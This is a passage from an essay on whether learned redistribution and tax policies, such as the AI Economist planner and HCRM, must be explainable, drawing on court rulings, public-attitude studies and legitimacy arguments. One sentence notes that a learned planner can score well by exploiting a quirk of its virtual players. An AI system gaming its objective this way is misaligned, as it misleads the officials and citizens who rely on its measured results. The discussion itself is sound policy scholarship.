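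Publishing code is insufficient because most people cannot read it, and even experts often cannot tell from reading a program how it will behave in every case. With machine learning, the code may describe only how the system learned, while the rule depends on the data. People also need a way to verify that the agency used the published program to make last year's decisions. The tax planner's training code, for example, contains no tax rates, and a taxpayer who downloaded the weights would have to trust that the same weights had set her taxes. The planner chooses rates at random from its probabilities, so she would also need a record of the random numbers to reproduce the choice exactly.

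Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is unnecessary because cryptography can provide some guarantees without it. Before the tax year begins, an agency could publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, so that the agency can't change them later without detection. After each decision, the agency could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the decision follows from the committed weights and the recorded inputs. A taxpayer could then check that the agency had applied the same rule to her as to everyone else, without seeing the rule or anybody's income.

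Publishing code and data is a strong answer to the suspicion that an official made an exception, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the rule itself is unjust.

The main reply to the argument from insufficiency is that people rarely inspect the institutions that govern them themselves. Few patients read clinical trials, but they benefit when statisticians do. Similarly, a union, a newspaper or a university could test a tax planner on behalf of people who have never read code. One competent critic may be enough to find a fault that affects thousands. But this works only if such critics exist and have the time. So far, the code and data released in this field have attracted more people looking to build something new than to check old results.

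### Two court rulings on automated decisions

Courts have started to decide what people may demand to see. The following two cases deal with the difference between disclosing a rule and explaining it, though neither concerned reinforcement learning.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency actually applied to her data. A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

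The Court suggested that telling the claimant how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which works well for a credit score but could reveal other players' contributions under a redistribution planner. The Court also said that a company that believes an explanation would disclose trade secrets or other people's protected data must submit the information to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and could therefore see more than the claimant does.

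The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, believed the program was rejecting people entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025, the Spanish Supreme Court recognised Civio's right to the code.

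The two rulings are compatible because the claimants needed different things. The Austrian customer wanted to understand one decision about herself, and code would have been useless to her. Civio wanted to check a program for errors that affected many households, which it could not have done from a plain-language summary. BOSCO is also an unusually good case for publishing code because it applies conditions already set out in law, so an expert can compare the program with the law line by line. A learned tax planner has no earlier text to be compared with, and its source code would not contain the rule. An organisation like Civio would also need the weights, the simulator and the reward, and could then test the planner's behaviour but not its legal correctness.

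Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision with serious consequences for them, and of the main elements of that decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Since the right depends on which systems count as high-risk, people may be unable to use it in practice until the postponed rules apply. The right also concerns individual decisions. A planner that set one tax schedule for a whole country would be making something more like a law, so a taxpayer might find that Article 86 covered the calculation of her bill but not the choice of the rates.

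### Disclosure and gaming

A common objection to publishing a rule is that people will exploit it. High earners in the AI Economist did so by moving income between tax years. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that some workers reduced their productivity to qualify for a lower tax bracket and then increased it again. All the workers saw the rates, and none could hide income.

Whether this saves tax depends on how the schedule's rates change with income. Suppose a worker earns 320 coins over two years. The table compares two schedules. One imitates the learned schedule with invented rates: 60% on the first 9 coins, 20% from 9 to 39, 70% from 39 to 160, and 20% from 160 to 510. The other applies the 2018 US federal rates, which rise from 10% to 37%, to the same brackets. The table shows total tax before the revenue is returned.

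| Income in the two years | Invented schedule | Rising US rates |
|---|---|---|
| 160 and 160 | 192.2 | 65.3 |
| 39 and 281 | 131.7 | 78.2 |

Under the invented schedule, uneven work saves her about 60 coins. In the good year, her additional income falls in a bracket taxed at 20%, and in the bad year she avoids the one taxed at 70%. Under rising rates, the same plan costs her about 13 coins more. This holds generally. If *T*(*z*) is the tax on income *z* and marginal rates never fall as income rises, then

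*T*(*x*) + *T*(*y*) ≥ 2 × *T*((*x* + *y*)/2)

for any two incomes *x* and *y*, so nobody can lower her total tax by making her income less even. Zheng and colleagues' results agree with this, since they saw no such gaming under the US schedule. A government can therefore publish a schedule with rising rates without inviting this particular trick. With a schedule like the learned one, it would have to accept some gaming or keep taxpayers ignorant of their own rates.

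This supports the reply that a rule which works only while it is secret is badly designed. The standard example of a rule that works when public is the strategy-proof auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Under the usual assumptions, bidders who know this rule still do best to bid honestly. Secrecy would also have done little to prevent gaming in the simulation, because the workers learned by trial and error and could have learned much of how to game the tax rule from their tax bills. In real life, people with good advisers would learn this first.

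A policy can also still work when people game it. The AI Economist's planner lost more revenue when workers gamed more, but it still collected more than the alternatives and achieved higher welfare. It was trained with workers who saw the rates and exploited them, so its results already included the effects of gaming. This is a good reason to publish a schedule during training as well as afterwards.

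Publishing the planner's weights is riskier than publishing the schedule, because the planner uses last year's incomes to set new rates. In an economy of four, a rich worker with a copy of the network could calculate how much to earn this year to lower her rates next year. Among millions of taxpayers, one person's income would make almost no difference, but a large employer or an organised group might still influence the rates. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that learned mechanisms are not guaranteed to withstand strategic participants, and that someone could probably train a participant to disrupt them. An attacker with the weights could do this training in private. A friendly tester could do the same before the policy took effect if she received the weights first.

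Tacchetti and colleagues also point out that, even before there is a rule to publish, people who know a planner will learn from their behaviour may change that behaviour to influence the result. A player in a pilot game might refuse to contribute under every rule that favours the poor, in the hope that the planner will learn to avoid such rules. Researchers who want the players' informed consent can't prevent this by keeping the purpose of the data secret. They could limit how much any single player affects the training, or test whether the learned rule changes when they leave out a suspicious group of players.

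Some secrecy is compatible with a public rule. A tax office can publish how it calculates every bill without announcing which returns it will audit next month. The reply to the gaming objection applies to the rule that determines what people owe, because people need to know that rule to plan and to object. They have no similar claim to know when they will be audited.

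## How much should explainability count against better results?

An official choosing between the two policies from the common-pool study has to weigh income against explainability. People earned somewhat more under the retrained planner, but the formula fits on one line, and any player can use it to check her offer. How much income is worth giving up for the formula depends on what people want from a rule and what they can do once they understand it. It also depends on whether a government may impose a rule that nobody can explain, even if it works well.

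### What people say they would give up

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 participants, of what the public thinks of AI systems that are hard to explain. In one study, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for each system to be explainable, assuming it was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole cases and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples from the US and the UK gave average ratings of about 3.7 across all the uses. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the system distributed something scarce, as a redistribution policy does.

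People answered differently when they had to give up accuracy to get an explanation. In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, people moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The uses included allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane and hiring. On average, people preferred accuracy. High stakes and scarcity, the conditions in which people had said explanations mattered most, strengthened that preference, though only very slightly in the larger study.

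These answers are at best a rough guide to what people would accept in a tax system. The average preference in the larger study was only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the answers, so opinions varied widely. One end of the slider was a system with no accuracy, which few people would want however well they understood it. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that they may have made accuracy more attractive by defining it as making fewer mistakes. That definition fits a diagnosis better than a payout, because nobody can call giving the third tail player 4 coins a mistake without first deciding what she deserves.

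People who had more time to think gave answers that varied more with the setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two five-day citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members. The jurors compared three AI systems, with different levels of accuracy and explainability, in two healthcare scenarios and two others. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy, partly because people can learn from an explanation and improve their prospects. That reason also applies to a player who wants to earn more in the next round, or to a claimant who was refused a benefit. The evidence is thin, with only 36 jurors, but it suggests that a preference for accuracy in medicine may not carry over to redistribution.

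### What a clear rule helps people do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people gain from seeing how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York, most of them with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. For ordinary flats, all the versions predicted the same prices, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

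Participants who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw all eight weights were worst. Bell and colleagues found no such advantage for interpretable models, but the models they compared also differed in how they made decisions. Being able to predict the simple formula did not make people more willing to follow it, although for ordinary flats they would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

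The researchers also included flats that the model priced very inaccurately. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. The table compares how well people corrected such prices when they could see the model's weights and when they could not.

| Experiment | Participants | Difference in design | Correction of the worst errors by people who saw the weights |
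|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Worse without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked how odd the flat was. The fourth experiment supports this explanation.

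A short, visible rule should help a player in a redistribution game predict what she will receive, which is mostly what she needs. An official who supervises the rule has to notice when it treats someone absurdly, and publishing the formula may not help her unless someone also points out the unusual cases. Reading the formula can help a specialist find those cases, though. The researchers knew which flats would expose the error because they had read the weights. A specialist could likewise search a benefit formula for households it would treat absurdly before it came into force, and warn caseworkers about them.

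### Explaining a division to the people who share it

Giving one player a larger share leaves less for the others, whereas a price estimate takes nothing from anyone else. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied programs that divide things among people in ways mathematically guaranteed to be fair. Even so, 30% of participants thought their own result was less than fair, and 36% thought the same of the group's result. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, then tested whether explanations would help.

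In one study, 71 people in 23 groups divided snacks and drinks that they could take home. Each person gave points to the items she wanted, and a program assigned the items. Participants rated the fairness of the result, then saw an explanation of the program's principles and a table of everyone's points and items, and rated the fairness again. They could then change the division, first alone and then in discussion with their group, before rating it a third time.

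In interviews, participants said the principles alone did not make the result seem fair. The table had a larger effect, making the result seem fairer to some and less fair to others. One woman had wondered whether she received so many items because of her sex, and learned from the table that the other person had wanted only a few kinds. Other participants had been content until they saw how unevenly the points were spread. Twelve people blamed any unfairness on the group's ratings rather than the program, a conclusion that would shift blame away from a program's designers.

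Some participants discovered that they disagreed with the program's standard of fairness, which was to maximise the product of everyone's points. Suppose one division gives three people items worth 50, 55 and 60 points to them, and another gives them 90, 40 and 60. The products are 165,000 and 216,000, so the program would choose the second, while someone who cares most about equality would choose the first.

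The chance to change the division raised perceived fairness more than the explanations did. All the groups considered the program's division fair afterwards, although only 22% changed it. Many participants had tried to improve it and found they could not. But this stage always came last and included a discussion, so the study cannot separate the effect of control from that of talking.

The common-pool study changed the rule and its explanation together, but Lee and colleagues kept the division the same while people learned more about it. They found that explaining a division could lower its ratings as well as raise them. An explanation can succeed and still lower a rating, since the person who wanted a more equal division had learned something true and could now object. If officials cared only about acceptance, they would have a reason to keep such people uninformed. Ratings are therefore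 not enough to decide how much an explanation is worth, especially since players called HCRM transparent without having read its rule.

### The argument from legitimacy

Political philosophers offer a different reason for explaining a policy, which does not depend on whether people like the explanation. The argument has three premises:

1. A government owes the people it governs reasons for its rules, in a form they can assess.
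2. A policy that nobody can explain supplies no such reasons.
3. Good results do not cancel what the government owes.

If all three are true, good outcomes alone cannot justify a policy that nobody can explain.

The claim that governments owe reasons can rest on John Rawls's publicity condition. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes a well-ordered society as one in which citizens accept the same principles of justice and know that their main institutions generally satisfy those principles. Because the condition concerns principles rather than individual tax rates, a government could partly meet it by announcing that its planner maximises income multiplied by equality. It would still have to show that the taxes served that aim.

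Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that individuals need to understand institutions they cannot easily leave or avoid, such as tax systems and benefits offices, well enough to pursue their own interests within them and to object when an official treats them wrongly. HCRM's threshold for contributions is an example of the information they need.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. On his view, people who hold power over others need more than a good purpose to justify it. They must also use it within limits, under rules that others know in advance and can contest, and be authorised by those they govern. Citizens cannot hold officials to account unless they can find out whether the officials meet these conditions.

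Lazar gives the example of a town that uses a computer to choose 100 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies only those residents, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter but cannot prove that she has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give her authority because it tried to do so in secret.

Lazar requires officials to be able to explain the system, when asked, well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they are using their power properly. They need not explain every decision to every person. He thinks citizens need to know how tax rates come about and who controls the process, and he regards this as complementary to Vredenburgh's view that a taxpayer needs to understand her own bill. He also allows looser standards when little is at stake, so players who could earn at most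 £8 had a much weaker claim to an explanation than taxpayers would have.

### Do human officials explain themselves any better?

Designers can give some reasons for an opaque policy, though perhaps too few. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar's view requires those who govern with a computer system to reveal its decision rules, and to show that its training data are suitable evidence, that it is robust, and that it makes the right decisions for the right reasons. Designers can meet some of these demands without understanding their network, by publishing the objective, describing the people whose behaviour they used, and testing the policy on new groups. They would struggle most to show that the policy decides for the right reasons, since a planner can score well by exploiting a quirk of its virtual players.

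John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), object that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet. People often misjudge why they made a decision. We accept a judge's reasons in everyday terms, such as her beliefs and goals, without asking for a record of her brain activity, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that we should expect no more of a decision tool.

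In the Democratic AI study, human referees divided the fund without giving players any reasons, and each could follow a different rule. A player who rejected HCRM as a black box but accepted one of these referees would be applying a double standard.

This objection defeats a demand to explain every weight in the network, but it is weaker against a demand for reasons that people can use. A judge's stated reason may misdescribe her psychology, but it still commits her. The losing party can appeal against it, and the next person with a similar case can cite it. An explanation from a separate program does not constrain what the network does.

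A single algorithm can also affect far more people than a single judge. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions just by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

The comparison is weaker still for taxes, because the alternative to a learned tax policy is a law rather than an official's private judgement. Legislators may have motives they never admit, but the law they pass specifies who pays what. Citizens can read it and argue about it without knowing those motives.

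Officials can also use opacity as an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues recall a plan for distributing COVID-19 vaccines that placed administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula written by hand. Outsiders could check the excuse because they could read the formula. With a large network, they would find it much harder to tell whether the officials or the system had made the error.

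### When results might be enough

Alex London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), defends opaque tools by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London argues that when people understand causes poorly, showing that a method is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works. By the same reasoning, a planner that had done well in careful trials with people could be a better choice than a rule supported only by theory.

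His argument is strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as success. No player in the common-pool game benefits if the pool collapses early, so whether the pool survives is a fair test of a policy. But a trial of a redistribution rule measures whatever outcome its designers chose. If they chose votes, a rule that made the head player worse off would pass as long as enough tail players voted for it. Taxpayers also can't refuse a tax the way patients can refuse aspirin.

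Nussberger and colleagues use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for accepting answers without understanding them. A drug that works for unknown reasons may also be dangerous in combination with another. Likewise, a learned tax and a learned housing benefit might each succeed in a separate trial but together leave some families with almost nothing from an extra hour of work.

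Lazar rejects the view that competence alone gives someone the right to rule. He accepts, though, that a good enough purpose can outweigh objections to how officials use their power, provided they could not achieve something of comparable value by less objectionable means. Researchers can help check this condition, because it depends partly on how much worse the results are when a policy has to be interpretable.

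In the common-pool experiments, people earned at most modestly less under the formula, so either planner's results would do little to justify an opaque policy. A network would be easier to justify in an epidemic if thousands more people would die under the best readable rule. There is therefore no fixed number of coins or lives worth giving up for explainability. The case for an opaque policy gets stronger as the loss under the best readable one grows, but officials cannot claim that the loss would be large if they have not searched for a readable policy.

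### Can a vote replace the missing reasons?

The players in the Democratic AI study voted on rules they knew only from experience. They knew before meeting the two referees that they would have to choose one. Supporters of this method could say that experience is enough. Many people in ordinary elections also judge a government by how well they have lived under it, without knowing how its ministries work.

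Lazar replies that authorising someone to govern is like giving consent, and that consent is doubtful when the person giving it is uninformed. Patients who take aspirin, however, need not know how it works, only what it is for and what harm it can do. Voters would similarly need to know how a redistribution rule treats people in different positions, including positions that nobody in their own group occupied.

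Ten rounds may not be enough for a player to learn about HCRM's threshold. If her group always gave most of its coins, she could vote for HCRM without ever encountering the threshold. If the rule were a tax, she might discover the threshold only when illness reduced what she could pay.

Lazar also emphasises that people must be able to withdraw their authorisation. An annual vote would allow this and give an opaque policy more legitimacy than a single vote. But people would have to live with bad results before they could reject the policy.

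Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that training a system on votes or numerical rewards achieves only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representatives. Lee and colleagues saw how much votes and scores can miss when one person in their discussions explained that she wanted an item for her flight, and another agreed that she should have it. The program could not have taken that reason into account, because it received only the number of points she had given the item.

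### If the network proposes and people decide

Koster and colleagues rely on more than votes. They write that their results do not support "AI government", and they would have elected representatives put policies into effect. If those representatives had good reasons of their own for adopting a rule, it would hardly matter that a network had suggested it.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher explains why human involvement might become a formality under algocracy, or rule by algorithm. He worries that public decisions will come to depend on systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, leaving citizens fewer opportunities to take part. He considers resisting such systems, or adapting so that people can keep up with them, but doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing other things we value. Tacchetti and colleagues mention the same worry but respond only briefly that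 the research is at an early stage and may help people understand the risks.

The experiments on prices and snacks give some support to Danaher's worry, because in both the computer's proposal influenced people even though they had the final say. People who saw the model's inflated price for an unusual flat made higher estimates than people who had no model. In one of Lee and colleagues' groups, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more. A third person remarked that this would lower the giver's score, and the group left the division unchanged.

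The public seems to want AI to be explainable even when a person makes the final decision. Nussberger and colleagues' first 170 participants rated explainability as about equally important whether an AI made the decision or only advised a person.

For their decision to be more than a formality, officials would have to know which objective the designers chose and which they rejected, whose behaviour the virtual players imitated, and who loses under the rule. They would not have to understand every weight, but they should be able to pick an unfamiliar household, predict roughly how the policy would treat it, and defend that treatment to the people who live there.

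Officials must also be able to amend the rule. An official who read HCRM's beach plots might think it too harsh to return almost nothing to someone who gives 40% of their endowment. She could not correct this by editing the network's weights, so she would have to ask the designers to change the objective and retrain the planner, or write the rule herself with a lower threshold.

Officials could also draft their own proposal before they see the planner's, as participants in the third price experiment did with their estimates. The designers could supply several rules trained for different objectives, so that officials would have to choose between aims instead of just approving one. Neither measure has been tested with real policymakers.

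How much explainability should count depends largely on whether the network is still used after a policy is adopted. If a parliament enacted the common-pool formula, its members could debate the exponent and later amend or repeal the formula, and nobody would need the planner again. The AI Economist's planner sets new tax rates every year, so members who approved it would be approving rates they had not seen. To decide the rates themselves, they would have to vote on each new schedule, and someone would have to explain to them why the rates had changed.
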